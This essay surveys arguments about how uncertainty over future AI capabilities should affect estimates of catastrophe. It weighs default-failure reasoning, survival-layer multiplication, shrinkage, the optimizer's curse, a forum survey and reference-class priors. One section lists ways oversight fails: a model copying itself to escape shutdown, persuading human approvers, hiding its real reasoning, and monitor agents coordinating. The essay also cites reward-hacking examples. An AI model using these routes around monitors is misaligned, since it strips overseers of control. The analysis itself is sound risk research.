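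Several readers of the essay objected that the argument for default failure already assumes a theory of AI. One said that sceptics dispute exactly this theory, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random and unfriendly goal. Another compared the fear to worrying about an enormous bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. People who doubt the danger suspect that nobody can make the chemical or that it won't react, not that the bomb will be easy to defuse.

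The essay's author conceded much of this in the replies, saying they had never meant that AI is a default-failure project in the absence of any theory, and agreeing that the essay alone should not convince a sceptic. The essay's argument against Bob still works, because general uncertainty is no reason for optimism unless we have some reason to think that things go well by default. Pessimism likewise requires some reason to think that they go badly.

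Rockets are also an imperfect comparison because their builders can study the wreckage of a failed version and build a better one. Going from "first attempts usually fail" to extinction therefore requires a failure that nobody can survive or correct. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this by distinguishing "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, from "after", when it could do both. People can test their methods only on the weaker systems, but those methods must work on the stronger ones at the first attempt. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers cannot test in exactly the conditions it will face or bring back for repairs.

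The strength of this argument depends on how wide the gap is. If AI improves in small steps and fails in similar ways on both sides of it, engineers can learn most of what they need from failures that do limited damage. One reader of the essay expected this of systems built from language models, because they reason in ordinary language that people can read and correct. That hope now looks weaker. According to *Media Monitor*, Irving says the ability to hide thoughts from humans is increasingly common in the latest and most capable models.

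A more general reply to default failure, which Bales and colleagues trace to the psychologist Steven Pinker, is that people design AI and so can design it to be safe. Companies also have a commercial interest in avoiding disasters. But designers do not always get the behaviour they intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to steer in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In another, a system learned to collect shields for protection against monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These mistakes were harmless and easy to see. The two sides disagree partly about whether developers would notice a similar mistake in a much more capable system before it did serious damage.

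### Safety plans that assume limits

The essay's author is unsure what the first AI to surpass humans in scientific research will be able to do. This uncertainty makes the author more pessimistic about controlling such an AI, because a plan that depends on specific assumptions about its abilities is unlikely to work.

Irving's four dangerous abilities, listed earlier, illustrate such assumptions. Someone who plans to switch off a misbehaving system assumes it cannot copy itself to other computers, but Irving's account of hacking includes moving between computer systems. Requiring a human to approve important actions is of little use if the system can persuade the human to approve them. Developers who monitor a system's written reasoning assume the reasoning shows what the system is really doing. Using some AI agents to watch others fails if the agents coordinate.

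Not knowing what a system can do can increase the danger itself, regardless of how anyone estimates it. Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of two safeguards, one that works only against a system that hacks and another that works only against a system that persuades. Its new system has exactly one of these abilities, and each is equally likely. If the developers can find out which one it has, they can always choose the right safeguard, but otherwise they will choose the wrong one half the time.

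This example assumes that the developers would use the information if they had it, and that no affordable safeguard works against both abilities. When engineers don't know how heavy the traffic on a bridge will be, they make it stronger than they expect to need. Developers could likewise prepare for a system much more capable than the one they think they have, so that it would usually turn out less capable than they had prepared for. But this takes time and money, and companies racing one another may not want to spend either. Nobody knows how large the margin would have to be, because bridge builders have some idea of the heaviest possible lorry but AI developers have no comparable maximum.

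So the argument is strongest against confidence in a particular safeguard. It gives more reason to lower that confidence when the safeguard relies on narrow assumptions and when developers would be slow to replace it.

If Irving is right that the basic disputes will outlast the chance to change course, people will have to choose a plan before they learn what they need to know. He also says that the chance of survival depends on AI's abilities, AI's motives and human actions, so his 50% must include judgments about all three. Unresolved debates alone do not lead to 50%, because someone who found the same debates unresolved could just as well say 10%.

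### What intelligence cannot do

The arguments so far all assume that greater intelligence brings much greater power, but in some tasks it brings none. Even the cleverest opponent can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. *Vingean uncertainty* itself says that superior minds may be predictable in very simple, closed domains where people already know the best play.

Poor data can have a similar effect. A commenter on the default-failure essay argued that medical knowledge is so unreliable that for many questions the best known method is a simple decision tree. A superintelligence with the same records might do little better. Some events are also unpredictable in principle. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, enough to turn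 an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no amount of intelligence can predict its path beyond those 12 bounces.

Slow action is another limit. The same commenter cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says how much a whole task speeds up when only part of it does. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, then:

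Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If researchers spend 60% of a project thinking and 40% waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of Amodei's views on the subject, lists slow experiments, missing data, complexity, physical laws and people who resist change among the limits on what AI can achieve.

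These limits are real, but it is hard to say at what level of capability they would constrain AI. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines how human experts use mental simulation and pattern recognition, and concludes that AI could substantially improve on them. It finds that the limits of prediction set hardly any meaningful upper bound on AI's capabilities. It also considers it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks.

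To be dangerous, an AI system would need only a large enough advantage over people, who also have to cope with noisy data and slow experiments. It would not have to approach the limits of what is possible. It would not always need long-range predictions either, because it could react to events as they happen. A pinball player cannot foresee 12 bounces but can watch the ball and use the flippers.

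The objection is therefore stronger against some dangers than others. If an AI needed to invent new weapons and build factories for them, the work could take a long time and people might notice. Hacking can be much faster, since it happens inside computers. Persuasion is in between, because systems can talk to millions of people at once but have only noisy information about what will convince them. Someone who believes that catastrophe would require new physical technology should find these limits more reassuring than Irving should, since the four abilities Irving describes don't require any.

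### Four ways to survive

Most arguments for doom ask how AI could destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could avoid it. They start from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they think this can happen in four main ways:

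- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Against this, AI systems may help to improve AI, and large numbers of human-level systems could be dangerous even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful. But people disagree about the danger, governments and companies want the benefits, and anyone who stops may fall behind a rival. Serious accidents might produce a ban, though it would have to last for a very long time.
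- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity. It would not have to love people, and indifference could be enough. But it might still compete with them for resources, and if indifferent systems simply went off into space, companies would build others that were more useful to them.
- Oversight: powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it. Their methods all have weak points, such as a human supervisor or a switch that might fail.

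The philosophers treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes have to line up before anything gets through. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. The chance of doom is the chance that all four fail:

P(doom) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*)

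They work this out for several imaginary people.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

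The strong optimist has nine times as much faith in each layer as the pessimist, but the pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times as high. Someone who gives each layer between 5% and 25% should put the chance of doom between about 32% and 81%. (The preprint gives 24% for the lower figure, which is a slip, since 0.75 to the fourth power is about 32%.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is significant, say at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity, there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. Anyone who puts the overall risk below 5% must then be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. They argue that optimists therefore have to take quite strong positions on particular survival stories.

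Their time frame partly explains their pessimism about oversight. They ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and small risks add up over that long. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be about 63%. Their figures are therefore not comparable with Hubinger's, which cover the next decade. They also count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as doom. People thinking mainly about the coming decades could reasonably give much higher chances to a plateau and to successful oversight.

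The result also depends on how many layers one lists. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3.1%, and a sixth would cut it to 1.6%. The philosophers mention that one could add "other survival stories", though they see no reason to think this would vindicate the strong optimist. A sceptic could also reverse the method by listing everything that has to go wrong before humanity dies and multiplying those probabilities to get a small number. The multiplication is correct either way, but that doesn't make a list complete or its probabilities sensible.

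Uncertainty that affects several layers at once can raise the total chance of doom considerably. Suppose someone thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. Their chance of doom is the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, or about 33%. If they had instead taken the midpoint for every layer, 50%, and multiplied, they would have got only 6.25%, because this method leaves out the possibility that all four layers are weak together. Unknown capabilities could weaken several layers at once, because an AI much more capable than anyone expected would already have got past a technical plateau, and would probably be harder to align and to oversee.

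So moderate doubt leaves a sizeable chance of doom if the list of layers is roughly complete and none of them is very reliable. The claim that none is very reliable rests on the philosophers' arguments against each story. A reader who finds those arguments weak can accept the calculation and still reach an estimate close to the strong optimist's.

### Powers that nobody can describe

Quirk thinks the chapter on how humanity would lose is one of the book's strongest, but that it was hard to write. If Yudkowsky and Soares describe a particular attack, readers will find flaws in it and may think they have refuted the book. Refuting one attack proves little, because a superintelligence would have many ways to win and would need only one. But if Yudkowsky and Soares give no examples, they can offer only a vague promise that a superintelligence would think of something.

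This makes the claim hard to refute. Whenever a critic shows that a proposed attack would fail, its defenders can reply that a smarter mind would find a better one, and they could say the same even if no attack were possible. But by Yudkowsky's own rule of conservation of expected evidence, a long and serious search that finds no workable attack should lower his estimate of the danger at least a little.

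Defenders can answer that a beginner is right to expect to lose to a chess program without being able to describe how it will win, and that the same applies to a superintelligence. But the beginner can test this by playing a few games, and nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a superintelligence. One commenter on the default-failure essay noted that the optimists will have years of evidence if they are right about diminishing returns, but that there may be no time to learn if the pessimists are right.

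People can still test some of the premises on weaker systems, such as whether more capable AI beats experts in messy real-world contests and not only in games, and whether it tries to gain resources or avoid shutdown when nobody has asked it to. If it did neither as it improved, the case for catastrophe would be weaker, though a later system might behave differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers who cannot judge the whole argument that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". Quirk finds this persuasive, and it is a much weaker claim than their book's title. Someone who accepts it can't be nearly certain of safety, but could put the risk anywhere from 5% to 95%. Bales and colleagues likewise advise readers to treat the arguments about power-seeking AI as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not that it is very probable. Quirk doesn't think the exact figure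 matters much, and would oppose building superintelligence whether the chance of disaster were 10%, 50% or 90%.

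## The case that unknown capabilities should lower confidence in catastrophe

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks ignorance about future AI should make people distrust predictions of doom. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. Printing enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also preceded Europe's wars of religion and later carried the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People did no better at foreseeing the effects of fossil fuels or fire. Cowen concludes that no one, including Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology.

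He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including existential catastrophe from AI, as pretty unlikely.

Cowen also explains why people who think hard about AI become so worried. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to describe how everything might end than how a transformed society would hold together. People who try to work out the future from scratch grow more pessimistic the longer they talk, and they come to overestimate how predictable the future is.

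If he is right, people should discount the worry they pick up from long discussions, since they would have picked it up whether or not AI was dangerous. But he gives no evidence that long discussions have this effect, and people who study AI for years may become worried because they have learned something. Carlsmith describes the opposite error, in which people underrate a distant danger because it doesn't yet feel real.

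Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the slow technological change and American dominance that most living people have known are ending anyway. He also argues that AI could help with other threats to humanity, and he would rather America built it than China. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. These are arguments about what to do, and someone could accept them while thinking the risk was high.

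In an interview he introduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also puts the burden of proof on the people who are worried, arguing that they need to make a more convincing case. That demand is reasonable if we should start out thinking catastrophe unlikely, but ignorance about AI isn't a reason to start there.

### The alien starship

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thought people would probably survive, but he didn't think ignorance was a reason to believe it. He wasn't sure what Cowen's argument was, so he reconstructed it in three ways and tested them by imagining that astronomers had spotted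 a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

On the first reconstruction, things hardly ever kill humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either unless someone has a strong argument that it will. Alexander replies that AI that surpasses humans has no base rate, just as alien starships have none, because neither has ever appeared. People can look for similar cases, but different cases give different rates. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a rate of 0%. But by Alexander's count, there have been about a dozen times when a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which suggests a rate of 100%. Online forecasters call this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis".

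Neither figure is as firm as it sounds. A hundred harmless inventions don't show that the next one is perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, allows for this with a standard starting assumption about unknown frequencies. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the estimate for the next case is:

(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

With no extinctions in a hundred inventions, this gives about 0.5%. If we count only the inventions that looked capable of killing everyone, and there were ten, it gives 4.5%. For Alexander's dozen successions, the same formula gives 96%, but that assumes the dozen are real. When a reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* asked about early humans, Freitas-Groff replied that the true rate was "very unclear" and probably resembled the rate for species in general, which he puts at about 7% on average.

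In the second reconstruction, the future could go in a hundred different ways and human extinction is only one of them, so its probability is 1%. Alexander makes a similar list for the starship. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, they might want to buy uranium, or they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. Adding another hundred harmless possibilities to the list would halve the estimated danger, even if nobody had learned anything new about the ship.

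The third reconstruction is that if nobody can prove a danger, we should assume there is none. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied whether it did. Lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that a particular drug cures cancer because we know that most drugs don't, but we have no similar knowledge about starships.

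Cowen might reject all of these versions and reply that he was targeting the detailed story about how AI destroys humanity, and that each such story is improbable. He would be right, but the overall risk is the sum of the probabilities of many stories. If there are a hundred equally likely futures and everyone dies in thirty of them, each future has a probability of 1% and the risk of extinction is 30%. We can't work out from radical agnosticism how many of the hundred are fatal.

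### How people divide up the possibilities

Alexander's rule for total ignorance has a related problem. He says we should give a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives a different figure must be relying on some information.

Suppose we know nothing about how AI will turn out, so we give each possible outcome the same probability. If the outcomes are that humanity dies out or survives, extinction gets 50%. If we split survival into surviving with and without control of our future, extinction gets a third. If we then distinguish four ways of staying in control, there are six outcomes, and extinction gets a sixth. Each list covers every possibility without overlap, so ignorance gives us no reason to prefer one list over another. We also can't give every outcome 50% separately, because the three outcomes in the second list would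 then add up to 150%.

The same thing happens when people divide up time. The online post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A reader replied that the chance for any single decade should start far below 1%, because superintelligence could arrive in any of so many decades. Spreading the chance evenly over the next thousand decades gives each one 0.1%, while spreading it over the next ten gives each one 10%, and neither calculation uses anything people know about AI.

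Giving each outcome the same probability makes sense for the bent coin described earlier, because a coin has two sides and we know of nothing that favours either. Nothing comparable tells us how to divide up the possible futures of AI, so total ignorance supports neither Cowen's "distant possibility" nor an even chance. Alexander meant his rule for statements whose words we don't understand, and his 33% must come from other considerations. A better argument for lowering an estimate has to start from something we do know.

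### Pulling a rough estimate towards the prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made such an argument about charitable giving in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Some donors said that preventing human extinction had to be the best cause, because any imaginable chance of success would justify the money. Karnofsky objected that they gave a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement. He thought a rough estimate should barely change what we already believed, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

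He illustrates this with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site treats each beer as if it started with ten reviews at the average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores only 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage".

Most estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses two bell curves (normal distributions). One curve is the prior, and the other describes the likely error in the new estimate. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for him. Let the prior have its centre at *p* and a spread of *s*, and let the new estimate be *e*, with an error whose spread is *t*. The spread is the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one spread of its centre. Then:

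New centre = (*p*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

New spread squared = 1 / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

The new centre is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the estimate, with less weight on whichever is noisier. Tripling the estimate's standard error cuts its weight relative to the prior to a ninth.

Estimates of AI catastrophe differ by factors of thousands, so the formula is easiest to apply to powers of ten. Suppose someone thinks the risk is around 1 in 10,000, or 10 to the power −4, with a spread of one power of ten, and then hears an argument that it is 1 in 10, or 10 to the power −1. If the argument's error also has a spread of 1, the starting estimate and the argument count equally, and the new estimate is halfway between them at −2.5, or about 0.3%. If the error has a spread of 3, the argument gets only a tenth of the total weight, and the new estimate is −3.7, or about 0.02%.

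Unknown capabilities could justify lower confidence in catastrophe, because the argument for a 1 in 10 chance of it depends on guesses about what future systems will be able to do. The worse those guesses are, the larger the argument's error and the less it should change anyone's estimate.

The centre of the curve is the median, so the risk is as likely to be above it as below it. However, the person's credence should be the mean, because a credence today should equal the average of the credences that better information might lead to (the rule of conservation of expected evidence). For a bell curve in powers of ten, the mean is the centre multiplied by 10 to the power (1.15 × the spread squared).

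| What the person has heard | Centre | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the prior alone) | 0.01% | 0.14% |
| An argument for 1 in 10, with an error spread of 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| An argument for 1 in 10, with an error spread of 3 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The mean is about four times the centre in the second row and eleven times in the third, because a risk ten times higher than the centre adds far more to the average than a risk ten times lower takes away. Noise in the argument still lowers the credence, but less than it lowers the centre. From the second row to the third, the centre falls by a factor of about 16 and the mean by a factor of only five or six.

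Several noisy arguments can together be as informative as one good one. Karnofsky puts more trust in conclusions that unrelated lines of analysis support. Nine independent arguments for a probability of 1 in 10, each with an error spread of 3, would together have an error spread of 1 and bring the centre back up to 0.3%. The arguments for AI catastrophe are not that independent, since many of them assume that companies will build systems with goals of their own and would all fail if that assumption is wrong.

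### Extravagant claims and thin tails

Karnofsky also applies the formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you give him a few dollars. A naive calculation favors paying, because a big enough threat outweighs any doubt about whether it is real. Suppose we expect from experience that actions are worth about 0, with a spread of 1, and someone claims an action is worth *X*, with an error that also has a spread of *X*. By the formula, the action is then worth *X*/(*X*² + 1). That is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for 10 and about 0.01 for 100, so bigger claims should persuade us less.

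Toby Ord was one of the first people to comment, nine years before he published his table of risks. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, and said that he and his colleagues already did so informally. Presumably he would say that he adjusted his 1 in 10 estimate for AI this way. But he argued that the right prior for cases like Pascal's mugging is not a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale.

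The shape of the prior matters because a bell curve gives almost no probability to values far from its centre. Imagine someone who is 95% sure that advanced AI is an ordinary technology with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is more like the arrival of a dominant new species, with a risk of 1 in 2. Their median estimate is 1 in 100,000, but their overall probability of catastrophe is about 2.5%, nearly all of it from the second possibility. An uninformative argument would leave that probability at 2.5%. Karnofsky later wrote the Cold Takes essay about how AI could defeat all of humanity, so he evidently didn't think shrinkage ruled out the danger.

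### The optimizer's curse

Another reason for doubt is that the largest of several rough estimates tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) show this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because it is usually one with a large positive error.

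Rankings of hazards could have the same problem. If three hazards were equally dangerous and the errors in their estimates had a spread of one power of ten, the top-ranked hazard would typically look about seven times as dangerous as it was. A hazard that is harder to study than the others is also more likely to rank first. If its error had a spread of three powers of ten and the other two had a spread of one, it would rank first about 43% of the time and last just as often.

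Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a prior, which is set by treating the options as members of one group. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers use this approach, which statisticians call hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The method works well for beers because the site has thousands of them and their average is known. But Ord rated only about a dozen hazards, and it isn't obvious that the risk from asteroids is informative about the risk from AI.

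The curse also applies only to raw estimates. The person in Garfinkel's argument has already taken the prior into account in reaching 10%, so that figure needs no further reduction.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Another argument that uncertainty should be reassuring breaks the path to catastrophe into steps. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates used six steps slightly adapted from Carlsmith's 2021 report. People must have strong incentives to build advanced systems that plan and pursue goals, and safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones. The catastrophe must not be something that people deliberately ordered. Some of the systems must then seek power in harmful ways, they must permanently disempower humanity, and the result must amount to an existential catastrophe.

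Bates, a health economist, asked readers of three online forums for the probability of each step, assuming that people do build AGI, and got 42 responses. Multiplying the group's central answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates thought this figure was misleading because it ignores how widely the answers differed, so Bates ran a simulation that picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

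The results cluster at the low end because the risk is the product of the steps' probabilities, so one low probability keeps it low however high the others are. If all six steps have a probability of 60%, the risk is 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the risk falls to about 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back up only to 1.3%.

The risk came out below 3% in about 51% of the simulations. Bates concluded that the true risk is more likely than not under 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate. That estimate is the geometric mean of the odds, in which odds ten times lower shift the average as much as odds ten times higher. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.65%.

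The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why we see no aliens. Bates explains it with Alexander's example, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

The essay won a third prize in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Readers had already found several weaknesses in this essay.

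One objection was that picking each answer separately treats a person's answers as unrelated. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Multiplying the steps gives overall estimates of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because almost every mixture includes some of the first person's low answers. Bates agreed that this was the strongest objection. When each respondent's answers stayed together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%, though part of the difference may come from people who skipped questions.

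Another complaint was about the chain itself, which assumes that catastrophe requires six things to happen and that anything else means safety. Someone who sees AI as a project that fails by default, like the rocket with ten essential parts, would instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. The same procedure would then produce many worlds where survival is very unlikely, because a single low answer would lower the chance of survival rather than the chance of catastrophe. Bates had looked for other models with probabilities attached and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. One critic thought a survey using the opposite kind of model would give much higher figures for the risk, but that those would be just as unreliable.

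The result is also sensitive to extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The 1.6% therefore seems to reflect a few very confident respondents more than a general fact about uncertainty.

### Probably low, but not low on average

Even if we accept the simulations, a credence of 1.6% is too low. In 7.6% of them, the risk was above 35%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe. If the simulations fairly represent what someone believes, their probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, 9.65%.

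Bates illustrated why the full range still matters. Suppose an electrician wired 18% of the houses in a neighbourhood so badly that each has a 50% chance of catching fire in a given year, while the others have a 1% chance. A buyer who doesn't know who wired their house faces a risk of about 10%. Yet no house has a 10% risk, and the buyer's house probably has a 1% risk. The buyer's best option is to find out who did the wiring.

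An insurer can't ignore the bad houses, though. Out of a thousand houses, about 98 will burn down each year, and a company that set its premiums by the most common kind of house would collect enough to pay for only ten. For the same reason, expected harm depends on the mean risk. Someone can believe both that the risk is probably under 3% and that its mean is about 10%. If they have to decide on a precaution before finding out more, they can work out how much it is worth only from the 10% figure.

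Like Garfinkel, Bates therefore gives a reason to expect good news but doesn't show that today's credence is too high. Shrinkage can show that it is too high, because it lowers the mean as well as the median, but only for someone whose prior is low.

### Where the low prior comes from

The formula pulls an estimate towards the prior, whether the prior is higher or lower. In the example above, someone who started at 1 in 10,000 and heard a very noisy argument for 1 in 10 ended with a central estimate of 0.02%. Someone who starts at 1 in 10 and hears an equally noisy argument for 1 in 10,000 ends with a central estimate of 5%. (Powers of ten are a rough scale for risks this large, since no risk can exceed 100%.) Both people are right to give the argument they heard little weight, and their estimates still differ by a factor of 250.

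Freitas-Groff has made the most systematic attempt to find a starting point. He collected sets of past cases and worked out what each set would suggest about the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction over fifty years. Some of his results are below. The averages give more weight to the cases he trusts more.

| Reference class | What he counts | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
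| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes extinction, given that none has | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that an incident kills everyone | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Estimated chance of extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

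The prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on how he combines the classes, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. He finds that most of the classes don't support a chance of doom above 50%, but that the risk is too well grounded to dismiss as Pascal's mugging. The classes also suggest that AI is much more likely to take over a large share of humanity's resources than to kill everyone. He thinks the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control, should therefore fall between the chances of those two outcomes.

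The choice of prior within that range can matter more than the quality of the argument. The first person's prior was centred on 0.01%, and the argument for 1 in 10 moved the centre to 0.3% if its error was small and 0.02% if its error was large. With a prior centred on 4% and the same spread of 1, the same argument leads to centres of about 6% and about 4%. Uncertainty about AI's abilities is therefore very reassuring to people who regard AI as one more invention or hazard with an excellent safety record, but hardly reassuring to those who compare it to a new species.

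Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is still useful despite reference class tennis, because some comparisons are more plausible than others, and setting them out shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, the more weight people give to what humans have done to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

Alarming examples alone can't settle which comparison is best. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical precedents for each. These precedents can show that a kind of disaster is possible, but estimating how often it happens also requires counting the cases in which nothing went wrong. Cowen's examples of the printing press, fire and fossil fuels can't give a frequency either, because humanity survived all three.

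A low prior needs a reason to think that AI is like past inventions in the ways that matter for extinction. One possible reason is that people will continue to design, own and switch off AI systems as they do other machines. Whether they can depends on what AI will be able to do, so people who are unsure of its future abilities should also be unsure whether the low prior applies. Some people think that no set of past cases resembles superhuman AI closely enough to provide a prior, which would leave nothing to shrink an estimate towards.

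## The case that no probability is justified

In a BBC interview reported by Harford, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe them without seeing the evidence, and they think estimates of AI risk should be treated the same way.

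They don't object to academics or companies forecasting the risk from AI, and they largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom must give those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that no existing estimate of AI catastrophe comes with such a justification.

### Where a justified number could come from

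According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability by pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers they compare that person with, which is accurate enough for their business. Philip Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belongs to wider classes such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI far more unusual than anything Tetlock has in mind. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent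 AI or lose control of it.

Freitas-Groff's results partly support them, because the priors he drew from such comparisons cover a range far too wide for an insurer to use. But the comparisons still have some value, because even that range is evidence against being 99% sure of doom.

Theory can be used to estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people could control such a system.

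Even a large dataset may not be enough to justify a probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the frequency of attacks falls steadily as the death toll rises. Extending this trend to all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the trend holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the extrapolation extends it by a further factor of ten million. If the trend bends slightly downward beyond the data, the true figure could be a thousand times lower.

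That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The wording of the question can also matter a great deal. When researchers asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal suspects that people are influenced by the numbers they are shown, and that percentages may raise their answers just as the lightning example lowers them. Specialists might be less affected than these members of the public, but at least one of the two medians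 must be very wrong.

### What a good track record can show

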